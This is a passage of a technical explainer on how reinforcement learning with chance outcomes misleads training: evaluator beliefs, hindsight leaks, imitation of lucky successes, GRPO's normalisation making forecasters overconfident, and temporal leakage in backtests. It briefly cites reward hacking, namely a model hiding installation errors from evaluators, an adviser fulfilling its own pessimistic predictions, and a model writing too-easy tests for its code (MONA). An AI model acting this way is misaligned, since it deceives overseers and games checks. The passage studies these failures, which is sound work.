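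Engineers who know what the evaluator believes can try to infer the true values from the feedback. Some values may remain undetermined, a gap that Lang and colleagues call the *ambiguity*. For instance, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors, so engineers can infer only an average of the values of the two cases. In four simulated cases, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while a version that modelled the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small mistake about the evaluator's beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values.

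*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes evaluators' beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a robot hand is holding a ball, because real evaluators don't hold probabilities for every possible sequence of events. In an early experiment by other researchers, evaluators watching a video sometimes thought a hand had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of it. Engineers who knew about this mistake could attribute the approval to grasping, which is what the evaluators thought they saw. The ambiguity about what an evaluator values disappears if the evaluator's beliefs across all observations vary enough to separate the value of each possible combination of features. Lang and Forré suggest using the internal representations of large AI models to approximate human beliefs, but their paper is theoretical and they did not test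 this.

All of these failures can occur without information from after the decision, so under the test they are faults in the evaluator. They can usually be fixed by showing the evaluator more, whereas fixing a leak means restricting how training uses later information. Hindsight feedback is one way to show the evaluator more, because an evaluator who has seen the result does not have to rely on a prediction that the model can influence.

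### Is the distinction only verbal?

A sceptic might say that any biased training rule is an unbiased rule for some other objective. On this view, the adviser trained with leaked information is pursuing a strange goal, and the leak is a misspecified reward.

Such a redescription sometimes works. Capping the gambler's payouts distorts the right reward, but it is also an unbiased way to pursue a capped one. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) discusses a similar equivalence for GRPO. With right-or-wrong rewards and large groups, GRPO's division by the standard deviation amounts to maximising a transformed success rate. If a model has only one adjustable parameter and its average update varies smoothly with it, a matching objective always exists, because integrating the average update over that parameter produces one.

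With more parameters, there may be no such objective. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) studies a common form of policy-gradient training that discounts later rewards but leaves out a matching discount on later decisions. In its example, a program earns a reward only if it makes the right choice twice in a row. Training multiplies the update to the first choice's parameter by the discount factor, but not the update to the second's. If both updates came from one objective, changing the second parameter would affect the first update exactly as much as changing the first parameter affects the second update. The two effects differ by the discount factor, so no objective has these updates as its gradient.

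In another of their examples, the average updates lead to the policy with the worst possible return, both discounted and undiscounted. The discounted return approaches −1 and the undiscounted return −99, while the opposite policy would earn +1 and +99. The discounting is at fault and no future information leaks, but the example still refutes the sceptic's general claim.

The sceptic is right that "biased" means little without a stated goal. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats this update as a biased approximation of the undiscounted objective, because practitioners usually care about that objective. But the medical adviser's designers have stated their goal, which is recovery. The leak implicitly trains the adviser towards an objective that also depends on how quickly each treatment lowers a fever and how often the adviser already recommends it. Nobody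 chose that objective, and writing it down would require finding the leak first.

The two faults also need different checks. If the designers shuffle the day-three fever readings among all the patients, the readings no longer depend on the treatment, and the leaky adviser goes back to favouring injections. Shuffling does not correct an adviser rewarded with ratings. The designers can detect that fault by comparing ratings with recoveries, because one rises as the other falls.

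The two problems overlap when a model can influence the outcome used to score it. Suppose the adviser also predicts whether each patient will recover, and earns a reward if the prediction comes true. It could predict that a patient won't recover and then advise against any treatment. The reward is misspecified, because the designers didn't want the adviser to make its predictions true by giving bad advice. But the problem also depends on scoring with the realised outcome, since the adviser would gain nothing from bad advice if the designers scored its predictions only against the evidence available beforehand. Either correction would work here, so the test does not identify a single fault. A similar problem arose in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), where a model wrote the tests that would later score its own code and learned to make them correct but too easy.

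## What does a model learn when it imitates only the attempts that turned out well?

Engineers can train a model to imitate its successful attempts instead of adjusting it in proportion to its rewards. This turns reinforcement learning into ordinary prediction, which is simpler and more stable. But success depends on both the action and luck, and the model can copy only the action.

### Asking for a high return

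The most general version of the method also keeps the failures. Engineers record many attempts, label each with the return it eventually earned, and train a model to predict the action from the situation and the return. To use the model, they give it the current situation and a high return, then take the action it predicts. In 2021, Decision Transformer made this approach popular by using the same kind of neural network as language models.

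Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, used Bayes' rule to work out what such a model learns from unlimited data. Let β(a | I) be the probability that the recorded policy took action a, and let g be the requested return. The trained model then takes action a with probability

β(a | I) · P(g | I, a) / P(g | I)

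The fraction compares how often this action led to the requested return with how often the recorded policy got that return overall. The action's other possible results do not appear in the formula.

In the running example at p = 0.4, suppose the recorded policy took the safe 5 half the time and the gamble that pays 10 or nothing the other half. Winning gambles make up 20% of its attempts and are the only ones that pay 10. A model asked for 10 therefore gambles with probability 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.2 = 1. It earns 4 on average, less than the safe option's 5 and the recorded policy's 4.5.

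More data does not help, because every attempt that received a reward of 10 was a gamble. Asking for a reward of 5 would produce the safe option every time, but the person asking would already have to know that 5 is the best average available, which is what training was supposed to determine.

Imitating only the top-scoring fifth of attempts has the same effect, because that fifth consists of exactly the winning gambles here. Brandfonbrener and colleagues derive similar guarantees for the two methods in general. The main difference is that filtering discards whatever the model could have learned from low-scoring attempts.

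### The gambling experiments

Several groups raised this problem in 2022. Paster and colleagues built a gambling task with three options. The first always pays 1. The second pays 1 half the time but loses enough the other half to average −2.5. The third also loses money on average. When a random policy collects the data, a third of the attempts that paid 1 come from the second option. A model that imitates those attempts earns 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2.5 = −0.17 on average, while always choosing the first option earns 1.

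Two other experiments used games. In Connect Four, the opponent had a 20% chance of failing to play in the rightmost column, and some of the training games came from a player who always used that column. In a simplified version of the sliding-tile puzzle 2048, the reward was 1 for making a 128 tile and 0 otherwise. Decision Transformer did no better on 2048 with all 5 million recorded steps than with 5% of them.

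Their remedy, ESPER, replaces each attempt's return with the average return of similar attempts. One network sorts the attempts into clusters, and another predicts what the environment will do next, using the cluster label as one input. Training penalises the sorting network whenever its labels improve those predictions, so that the labels reflect the program's behaviour but not its luck. The policy then learns to predict actions from the average return of each cluster. In the running example, ideal clusters would separate the gambles, which average 4, from the safe choices, which average 5. No cluster averages 10, and a request for 5 produces the safe choice.

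Paster and colleagues prove that a model can reliably deliver a requested result only if, in the training data, knowing that result would not change the odds of what the environment does after each action. A result is safe to request if it does not depend on luck. Mesnard and colleagues give a similar condition for baselines, which can safely include a later fact if that fact does not depend on the action. A payout of 10 depends on both luck and the action, so it meets neither condition.

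The table shows each method's best average result over three runs, where the highest possible result is 1. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) is an established method that estimates the value of each action.

| | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The size of the gain on Connect Four is uncertain, because the paper's text gives Decision Transformer's best result as 0.2 instead of 0.8. ESPER needs a reasonably good predictor of the environment, and its two competing networks can be sensitive to training settings.

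Brandfonbrener and colleagues asked when the original method works without such a repair. They prove that it comes close to the requested return under three conditions: the return is common enough in the data, the environment is almost deterministic, and the request falls by the amount of each reward as it arrives. The average shortfall is then at most

ε · (1/α + 2) · H²

where ε is the chance that a step departs from its usual result, α is how often the requested return occurs, and H is the number of steps.

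Dividing by α means that a little randomness can greatly worsen the model's performance when it is asked for an unusually high reward. In one of the paper's examples, with illustrative numbers, one option always gives a reward of 0.99, and another has a 1% chance of giving 1 and otherwise gives nothing. A model asked for 1 always picks the second option and gets an average reward of 0.01.

Sometimes no request will get the best achievable result from the model. Suppose one option succeeds 99% of the time but the recorded policy chose it only 1% of the time, while the other succeeds 1% of the time and the policy chose it 99% of the time. Each option accounts for half the successes, so a model asked for success picks each one half the time. It succeeds in 50% of its attempts, although always picking the first option would succeed in 99%.

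Even when outcomes don't depend on chance, good returns in a long task can be so rare that the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of steps. More data would eventually fix this problem.

Later researchers confirmed the problem in simulated driving, where the success of a turn can depend on how another driver behaves. In *Uncertainty-Aware Decision Transformer for Stochastic Driving Environments*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2023) estimate how much each new event changes the expected return. Their model learns from the return up to the next uncertain moment in predictable stretches, and imitates the recorded expert without using returns in uncertain ones. Its driving score was 5.2 points higher than those of strong alternatives in familiar scenarios and 6.5 points higher in new ones. Others have replaced the realised return with an estimate of the expected one, which is closer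 to ESPER's approach.

### When imitating successes does help

In the example with the rarely tried option, the recorded policy succeeded only about 2% of the time, so a model that succeeds half the time is much better, even if it is far from the best possible. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves more generally that if success is a yes-or-no result and is exactly what the designers want, perfectly imitating the successful attempts cannot lower the success rate, even when chance plays a part. Actions that succeed more often than average make up a larger share of the successful attempts than of all attempts, so imitation makes them more common.

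Imitating only the successes may barely improve a model. In Russo's example, two options succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Starting from an even split, imitating the successes raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible gain. For a single decision, the relative gain equals the variance of the options' success rates divided by the square of their mean. The success rate therefore never falls, but it rises very little when the options are nearly equal.

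The gambler does worse because defining success as "paid 10" wrongly treats a safe 5 as no better than a loss. Russo describes a faithful alternative, which keeps each attempt with probability proportional to its reward. Here that means keeping every 10, half of the 5s and none of the 0s. The table compares the filters after one round of exact imitation, starting from an even split.

| Attempts kept | Share of gambles, p = 0.4 | Average reward, p = 0.4 | Share of gambles, p = 0.6 | Average reward, p = 0.6 |
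|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 4.50 | 50% | 5.50 |
| Those that paid 10 | 100% | 4.00 | 100% | 6.00 |
| Those that paid at least 5 | 29% | 4.71 | 38% | 5.38 |
| In proportion to reward | 44% | 4.56 | 55% | 5.55 |

Only the proportional filter moves the policy in the right direction in both cases. Each threshold beats it in one case and does harm in the other, and choosing the right threshold requires knowing which option is better. Russo found a similar trade-off in a simulation with 100 options, one reliably good and the rest mediocre and volatile. Moderately high thresholds picked out the good option faster than the proportional filter did, but very high thresholds favoured volatile options that occasionally produced an extreme result.

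All three filters remove every losing gamble, yet two of them reduce gambling at p = 0.4. How often the model learns to gamble depends on how many attempts of each kind survive the filter, and removing the losses leaves fewer gambles to imitate.

Whether it is safe to drop the losses also depends on which outcome is assigned a reward of zero. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes a common form of fine-tuning that weights each attempt by its reward and removes those with negative rewards, because training on them can make the model collapse. Suppose the designers of the gambling program measure profit relative to the safe option. A win is now worth +5, a loss −5 and a safe choice 0, so only winning gambles have any weight and the model learns to gamble every time. Subtracting 5 from every reward would not change the average update of a policy gradient that uses all the attempts,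 because the 5 is just another baseline.

### One round of filtering and repeated updates

Russo shows that, with yes-or-no rewards, the first small step of imitating successful attempts matches a step of REINFORCE, a policy gradient method, except for its size. REINFORCE then collects new attempts after each step, whereas imitation that continues on the same batch keeps moving the model towards the mix of actions in the original successes and stops when the model matches it.

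With the proportional filter at p = 0.4, one full round of imitation reduces gambling from 50% to 44%, however long the model trains on that batch. If engineers repeat the process with new attempts, the odds of gambling fall by a fifth each round, and gambling drops below 1% after 21 rounds. Repeating the process doesn't help with the top-fifth filter, because after one round the model always gambles and new batches contain no safe attempts to imitate.

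### Language models that learn from their successes

Two methods applied these ideas to language models in 2023. In *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback*, Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023) train a model on pairs of answers labelled "Good" and "Bad", then put "Good" in the prompt when they want an answer. When human evaluators compared summaries, they preferred this method's 45.3% of the time and RLHF's 30.8% of the time, and rated the rest as ties.

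In *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) change the instruction to match the model's answer. If the model is asked for a correct answer and gives a wrong one, they can still train on that answer by pairing it with an instruction to answer wrongly. Across 12 reasoning tasks, this method outperformed PPO by 11.2% and imitation of only the correct answers by 32.6%.

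Training on the failures as well, under a different label, does not remove the effect of luck. If "Good" meant that a recommended investment had made money, asking the model for a good answer would still favour gambles, by the same application of Bayes' rule. Neither experiment could have revealed this, because the success of the summaries did not depend on uncertain future events, and the reasoning tasks included counting objects and sorting words, where the prompt determines the answer.

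Filtering is the more common practice today. Lambert calls it rejection sampling and describes it as widely used but poorly documented. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats it as a standard way to train agents, meaning models that carry out tasks over many steps. *Marathoner* (2026) ran a large model on 53,000 tasks with each of three sets of tools, then trained a smaller model on the 40,820 successful attempts, about a quarter of the total.

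In *daVinci-Agency* (2026), fine-tuning on unfiltered attempts lowered a model's average score on five benchmarks from 0.405 to 0.205, while fine-tuning on filtered attempts raised it to 0.421. An agent's failed attempt often contains real mistakes, and a model that imitates it would learn to repeat them.

Training only on successful attempts is reasonably safe when the prompt settles what counts as correct, as in arithmetic, or when a repeatable test checks the work, because the same answer would pass again. Russo adds that writing text is deterministic, since each chosen word is added to those before it, so a model that repeats the choices reproduces the whole successful answer. A wrong method can still reach the right answer by luck. To reduce this risk, the filter in *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) favours questions on which several sampled attempts agree.

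Attempts that agree can still all succeed by luck, as when four attempts recommend the same risky share and it rises. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) reports trading simulations in which two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 points apart on average. Across 91 runs of six models, none earned a statistically significant return beyond what its exposure to the market and to common investment styles explained. Training on the most profitable of those runs would mostly teach a model to copy lucky trades and whatever exposure happened to have made money. The same problem arises when success means that a user made a purchase or that a single laboratory experiment worked.

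Selection can mislead engineers in a similar way when they choose between versions of a system. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a change that truly lowers performance by one unit, measured with random error whose standard deviation is also one unit. If engineers accept the change only when it appears to help, the average measured improvement in the accepted cases is about half a unit.

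Filtering forecasts by how well they scored can teach a model to give worse probabilities. Suppose the evidence supports a forecast of 0.7, and a model gives 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 equally often. Engineers collect one of each and keep the one that scores best once the result is known. If the event occurs they keep 0.9, and if it does not they keep 0.5, so they always discard the correct forecast. A model that imitates the forecasts they keep gets an average log score of −0.74, which is worse than the −0.69 from before filtering and the −0.61 it would get by always answering 0.7.

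Ranking forecasts in pairs has a related weakness, because the ranking doesn't reflect the size of the error. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025), the forecast closer to the result wins, so 4% beats 8% if the event does not happen. In the example above, 0.9 would beat 0.7 in 70% of pairs, although 0.9 gets the lower score on average.

*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024) describes fine-tuning a model on forecasts that had scored better than the average of a human crowd, and warns that this selection could cause overconfidence. To guard against this, the researchers discarded forecasts more than 0.15 away from the crowd's and averaged the rest with the crowd's before training. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured the gambling effect itself in a language model, for instance by fine-tuning one copy on filtered attempts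 and another on reward-weighted attempts at a task with known odds. The argument that language models show this effect rests on Bayes' rule and on experiments with smaller models in games and simulated driving.

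## Why can reinforcement learning on chance events make a model overconfident?

Policy-gradient training uses every forecast, so it avoids the error of keeping only the forecasts that happened to score best. It can still make a model badly overconfident when it uses GRPO, because GRPO divides each reward by the standard deviation of its group.

### Scores that reward the true probability

A forecaster's reward has to depend on both the probability it gave and what happened. The obvious rule sets the reward equal to the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual result, so a forecast of 0.7 scores 0.7 if the event happens and 0.3 if it does not. If the true probability is 0.7, an honest forecast scores 0.58 on average, but a forecast of 0.9 scores 0.66 and a forecast of 1 scores 0.7. The rule therefore rewards a forecaster for giving a probability that is too extreme.

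Under a *proper scoring rule*, no forecast has a higher average score than the true probability. If every other forecast scores strictly lower, the rule is *strictly proper*. The log score from the earlier forecasting examples is strictly proper. So is the Brier score, which is minus the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting the result as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If q is the true probability, a forecast of r has an average Brier score of

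−q(1 − r)² − (1 − q)r² = −q(1 − q) − (r − q)²

The first term on the right is the penalty due to chance, which no forecaster can avoid. The second is zero only when r = q. When q = 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 scores −0.21 on average and a forecast of 0.9 scores −0.25.

The two scores differ most in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. The log score has no lower limit, while this Brier score never falls below −1. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, a March 2026 account of a model trained by the forecasting company Mantic, reports that training was steadier with the Brier score and suggests that the score's limited range is why. Engineers can set a minimum for the log score, but Ye and colleagues show that this makes it slightly improper. For example, if every probability below 0.001 counts as 0.001, a forecaster loses nothing by calling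 a 1-in-2,000 event impossible.

### How GRPO turns scores into updates

When GRPO trains a forecaster, each answer in the group ends in a probability, and the training program scores all the answers against the same event. It subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's scores plus a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The result is the advantage for every word of that answer.

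The group average also depends on the outcome, but it is harmless as a baseline because the other forecasts don't depend on this one. A variant called REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) averages only the other answers' scores and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards makes updates similar in size from one question to the next. On a mathematics problem with a fixed answer, a given set of attempts has only one possible standard deviation, but a set of forecasts has two, one if the event happens and another if it does not. The divisor used in the update therefore depends on what happens after the model makes its forecasts.

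### Two forecasts of the same event

Suppose the true probability is 0.7 and the group consists of two answers, 0.7 and 0.9, with the Brier score as the reward.

| | Event happens (70%) | Event does not happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the 0.7 forecast | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 |
| Score of the 0.9 forecast | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.25 |
| 0.9 forecast minus group mean | +0.04 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
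| Standard deviation of the group | 0.04 | 0.16 | |
| 0.9 forecast after division | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

Before the division, the overconfident forecast of 0.9 correctly has a small negative advantage on average. It gains a little when the event happens and loses four times as much when it does not. The division makes the gain and the loss equal in size, so the sign of the average advantage depends only on which outcome is more frequent. Because the event happens more often than not, training now makes the 0.9 forecast more likely. Dividing by a fixed positive number would not have changed the sign.

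When GRPO divides by the standard deviation in a group of two, it keeps only the order of the scores. It then has the same weakness as ranking pairs of forecasts by which one came closer to the result. The higher forecast scores better whenever the event happens, so at a true probability of 0.7 its average advantage is +0.4, whether the pair is 0.7 and 0.9 or 0.98 and 0.99. Training therefore keeps pushing forecasts up, all the way to the top of the scale.

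### Why larger groups have the same problem

Bereket and Leskovec derived an approximate formula for larger groups. Let S(r, 1) be the score of forecast r if the event happens and S(r, 0) its score if it does not. Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average scores of the model's forecasts in the two cases, and σ₁ and σ₀ their standard deviations. Leaving out the tiny constant, the average advantage that GRPO assigns to r is about

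q · (S(r, 1) − μ₁) / σ₁ + (1 − q) · (S(r, 0) − μ₀) / σ₀

Without the two divisors, this is the correct advantage. If the divisors are equal, the division only changes the size of the update. The derivation assumes a large group and ignores that the mean and the standard deviation come from the same answers.

Ye and colleagues later proved a version for any number of outcomes, which becomes exact as the group grows. If the model's current policy and the evidence it has found are held fixed, training acts as if each outcome k had a probability proportional to q(k) / σ(k), so outcomes under which the model's scores vary widely count for too little.

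For yes-or-no questions, this result has a simple consequence when the model's forecasts cluster tightly around some value m. Every smooth, strictly proper score then gives σ₁ / σ₀ = (1 − m) / m. The odds that training aims for are the true odds multiplied by the odds of the model's current forecast. At a true probability of 0.7, the targets are:

| Forecasts cluster around | Probability that training aims for |
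|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 |

The target is correct only when the forecasts centre on 0.5. It also stays above the current forecast, so a model that has reached the right probability keeps raising its forecast. Bereket and Leskovec found the same pattern when they simulated groups of 1,000 forecasts with a true probability of 0.7. The advantages were nearly correct when the policy spread its forecasts evenly from 0.01 to 0.99. They favoured overconfidence once the forecasts clustered around 0.7, and did so more strongly as the policy became more extreme.

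When a group's forecasts are close together, any smooth score is nearly a straight line across them, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the line's steepness. Each forecast's advantage is then its distance above the group's average forecast, counted as a gain if the event happens and as an equal loss if it does not. Up to a constant factor, this is the same as rewarding a forecast by the probability it gave to the actual result, which encourages overconfidence. A proper score avoids this problem by being steeper for one outcome than for the other, but the division cancels that difference.

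### What happened in training

Bereket and Leskovec first trained on artificial data with known probabilities. They sorted 10,000 yes-or-no questions into 20 categories, gave each category a random rate of "yes" answers, and drew the answers at those rates. In place of a language model, they used a table of adjustable numbers that produced a forecast between 0.01 and 0.99 for each category, with the log score as the reward.

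They then trained Qwen3-4B, a real language model with 4 billion parameters, on the gene-disturbance questions mentioned earlier. The answers came from a laboratory screen that used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to reduce the activity of about 2,000 genes. Half of the examples showed strong effects. The test used genes the model had not seen in training.

To measure calibration, they sorted the forecasts into ten bins and compared the average forecast in each bin with how often the answer was "yes". The *expected calibration error* is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. The table also gives accuracy, which is the share of forecasts on the right side of 0.5, and AUROC, which measures how well the forecasts rank "yes" cases above "no" cases (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

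| | GRPO | GRPO without division | RLOO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data: calibration error | 0.239 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Artificial data: AUROC | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Artificial data: accuracy | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Gene screen: calibration error | 0.292 | 0.036 | 0.040 | 0.038 |
| Gene screen: AUROC | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Gene screen: accuracy | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

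On the artificial data, the model trained with GRPO ended up forecasting 0.99 for every category whose true rate was above one half and 0.01 for every other. Its forecasts were right 75% of the time but implied 99% confidence, which accounts for the calibration error of about 0.24. Accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem, because moving a forecast from 0.7 to 0.99 doesn't change which side of 0.5 it is on. The ranking did get worse, because a 60% chance and a 95% chance both received a forecast of 0.99.

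In the gene experiment, the average reward on validation questions began to fall early in the GRPO run, which would have been a warning sign. The figure of 0.292 comes from late in the run because Bereket and Leskovec deliberately evaluated GRPO at the same stage as the other methods, to see where it would settle. An engineer who stopped training when the validation reward peaked would probably have got a less overconfident model.

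The experiments ruled out another possible cause of the overconfidence, the limit that GRPO and PPO place on updates from reused data. On the artificial data, the results barely changed when the model was updated ten times per batch instead of once, even under a very tight limit.

Their fix is to stop dividing by the group's standard deviation but still subtract the group mean. Subtracting the mean shrinks the average update slightly but doesn't change its direction. Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which other researchers had proposed for a different reason, makes the same change.

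### Replication in a larger model

Bereket and Leskovec trained only with the log score and only on yes-or-no questions, though their calculations suggested that training with the Brier score would be affected too. Ye and colleagues tested both scores on GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, using questions that could have more than two possible answers. They trained the model on each score with and without the division, using groups of 16 and changing nothing else.

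The division made the forecasts progressively worse on both scores, including the one not used as the run's reward. At the end of training, the differences in score were statistically significant, but the differences in accuracy were not. Ye and colleagues also split the Brier score into *reliability*, how closely the forecasts match observed frequencies, and *resolution*, how well they separate likely cases from unlikely ones. Most of the damage was to reliability, because the forecasts had become too extreme.

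This is strong evidence that the effect carries over to realistic forecasting. The proof covers forecasts made from the same information, but the answers in these groups came from separate searches that could find different articles. The proof also doesn't imply overconfidence in every case. With several possible outcomes, the division can flatten the probabilities or shift probability from one outcome to another. Ye and colleagues show that it sharpens the probabilities if the model's scores vary least under the most likely outcomes.

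Training without the division improved how the model turned evidence into probabilities. Ye and colleagues gave the original and trained models identical sets of articles and no search tools. The trained model's Brier loss was about 0.06 lower, on a scale from 0 to 2 where lower is better. It was also 0.035 lower when neither model had any articles, so part of the gain came from a better default forecast.

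### What does the division maximise?

For tasks with right-or-wrong rewards, Bay and Yearick work out the objective that the division implies. If k of G attempts are right, the standard deviation of the rewards is √(k(G − k)) / G. They show that GRPO's update is this number multiplied by a direction that favours the right attempts over the wrong ones. Without the division, the multiplier is the square of the same number. In large groups, it follows that GRPO raises

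2 arcsin √s

instead of the success rate s itself, a result that they credit to earlier work. The slope of this function is 1 / √(s(1 − s)). A small improvement therefore counts for 2 on a problem the model solves half the time, and for about 4.6 on a problem it solves 5% or 95% of the time.

The function rises whenever s rises, so the best way to answer any single problem stays the same. The division only shifts training towards very easy and very hard problems. For a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick calculate that problems solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time would receive 24.7% of the total update with the division and 13.9% without it. In a simplified simulation with 6,000 problems, the hardest quarter reached a success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. A designer who cares about hard problems might reasonably keep the division.

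This defence doesn't apply to probability forecasts, because their rewards are graded and every answer in a group shares the same event. The probabilities that training pushes the model toward also shift as its forecasts change, so they don't define a single objective for the whole run, as Ye and colleagues point out.

Right-or-wrong rewards can also be unsafe when all the answers depend on one chance event, though not in every case. For example, suppose a model only has to name the winner of an election, and 60% of its answers name the first of two candidates. The standard deviation of the rewards is √(0.6 × 0.4), or about 0.49, whichever candidate wins, so dividing by it does no harm.

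With three candidates, dividing by the standard deviation can make training favour the least likely winner most. Suppose A, B and C have chances of 40%, 35% and 25%, and the model names them in 50%, 40% and 10% of its answers. In a large group of answers, the average advantages without the division are +0.035 for A, −0.015 for B and −0.115 for C. With the division, they are +0.03, −0.05 and +0.06. C gets the largest advantage because the standard deviation of the rewards is smallest when C wins, so the division magnifies that result most.

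### What forecasters do now

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) dropped the division before Bereket and Leskovec published their explanation, in order to keep updates in proportion to the Brier score. It also changed the baseline and added safeguards, such as a filter for gibberish, to stop training from collapsing over more than 100,000 events.

Later projects made the same choice. Turtel and colleagues trained their 32-billion-parameter forecaster in groups of four and subtracted only the group mean. Its calibration error on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus fell from 0.218 to 0.104. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model did not reduce the error, which was 0.229.

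The Thinking Machines post describes Mantic's model, which started from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and trained on about 10,000 questions with the Brier score and without the division. Its test score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where answering 50% to everything earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. The final score was slightly better than those of the best general-purpose models in the comparison. Neither project reports a matching run with the division, so their results show that training works well without it, but not how much leaving it out contributed.

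The division can also cause problems other than poor calibration. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) studies agents that earn extra rewards for predictions while they carry out household tasks in a text game. Training collapsed only when all three of these were present: the prediction reward, the division, and groups in which every attempt at the task had failed. Attempts in such a group earn no task reward, so the division can magnify small differences in the prediction reward. In single runs without the division, the agents scored 51.6% with the prediction reward and 52.6% without it, which suggests that the extra reward was not helping.

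### When is it safe to keep the division?

Ye and colleagues show that, for large groups in which every outcome is possible, the division preserves the right target if and only if the model's scores vary equally under every outcome. A forecaster rarely meets this condition except near the start of training, when its forecasts may still spread evenly around 0.5. Adding a large constant to the standard deviation would also make the division nearly harmless, because the divisor would then hardly depend on the outcome. In practice the constant is tiny, and Ye and colleagues used one millionth in their runs.

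When the prompt determines the right answer, the division has no chance outcome to distort. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* argues that in this case the division acts as an adaptive step size, and reports more stable training and better convergence on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that the division made little difference when rewards were sparse and free of noise. When the rewards came from a model that predicts human preferences, and were therefore noisy, removing the division improved the quality and variety of the answers. If several answers are about equally good, most of the variation in their scores is noise, and the division enlarges it.

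Subtracting the group mean is not always safe either. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) considers rewards that depend on the other answers in the group, such as a bonus for variety. An answer can then change the other answers' rewards, and subtracting their mean penalises it for raising them.

Gao and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model to reproduce the range of answers that people give to opinion surveys, with a penalty when answers in the same group matched. With two answers per question and no division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, GRPO drove the model towards the majority answer, and its squared error rose from 0.20 to 0.49. When they instead credited each answer with its effect on the whole group's reward, the error fell to 0.08. A forecasting reward would have the same problem if it included a bonus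 for disagreeing with the rest of the group, but an ordinary log or Brier score doesn't, because it depends only on the answer's own forecast and the event.

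## How does the answer leak into training on past events?

A forecaster with a correct reward can still learn the wrong skill if it can find the answer instead of predicting it. This risk is common because developers usually train forecasters on events that are already over. They can score a prediction about last year's election in seconds, rather than waiting a year for the next one, and can include thousands of such questions in a single training run.

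Each training example needs a question, a cutoff date on which the forecast supposedly takes place, evidence from before that date, and an outcome that the training program uses only for scoring. Researchers also test forecasters this way, a method called *backtesting*.

*Temporal leakage* occurs when a forecaster has access to facts from after the cutoff. *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models* (Sarkar and Vafa, 2024) defines its effect on forecasts. Nobody can predict luck from the information available at decision time, so a forecast that uses only that information has zero covariance with the luck in the outcome. If the covariance is not zero, the forecasts have *lookahead bias*. For example, a program that keeps predicting fair coin tosses correctly must have information about how they landed.

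### Documents from after the cutoff

Many forecasters gather evidence with a search engine restricted to pages from before the cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that these restrictions are unreliable. Publishers update pages without changing the date, and an old article can have current news in its sidebar. One search limited to January–September 2024 returned a page dated 14 January that mentioned Nihon Hidankyo's Nobel Peace Prize, which was announced in October.

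A search engine's choice of results can leak information about later events even if every page is old. A search for "jan 6" limited to dates before 2020 returned an article on how the Electoral College works, although that date had no strong link to US politics until 2021. Paleka and colleagues suspect that search engines rank old pages partly by what later proved important.

*TEMPO* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) measured how often facts from after a cutoff date appeared in a model's answers. When the model predicted athletes' salaries using search results with a strict date filter, an average of 18.2% of the claims in its answers came from after the cutoff, compared with 8.1% when it had no search results. In another task, a search for a question set in December 2019 returned a company's spending figures from 2025.

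Developers can have a program discard articles that contain later facts, but it will miss some. Discarding articles also changes the evidence. A discarded article might have pointed to the wrong answer before its publisher updated it, and a forecaster at the time would have had to deal with that. A fixed archive of reliably dated pages is safer. To avoid hindsight in the ranking of search results, developers can use an older search model or simple word matching, though these may find less useful evidence.

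### What the model already remembers

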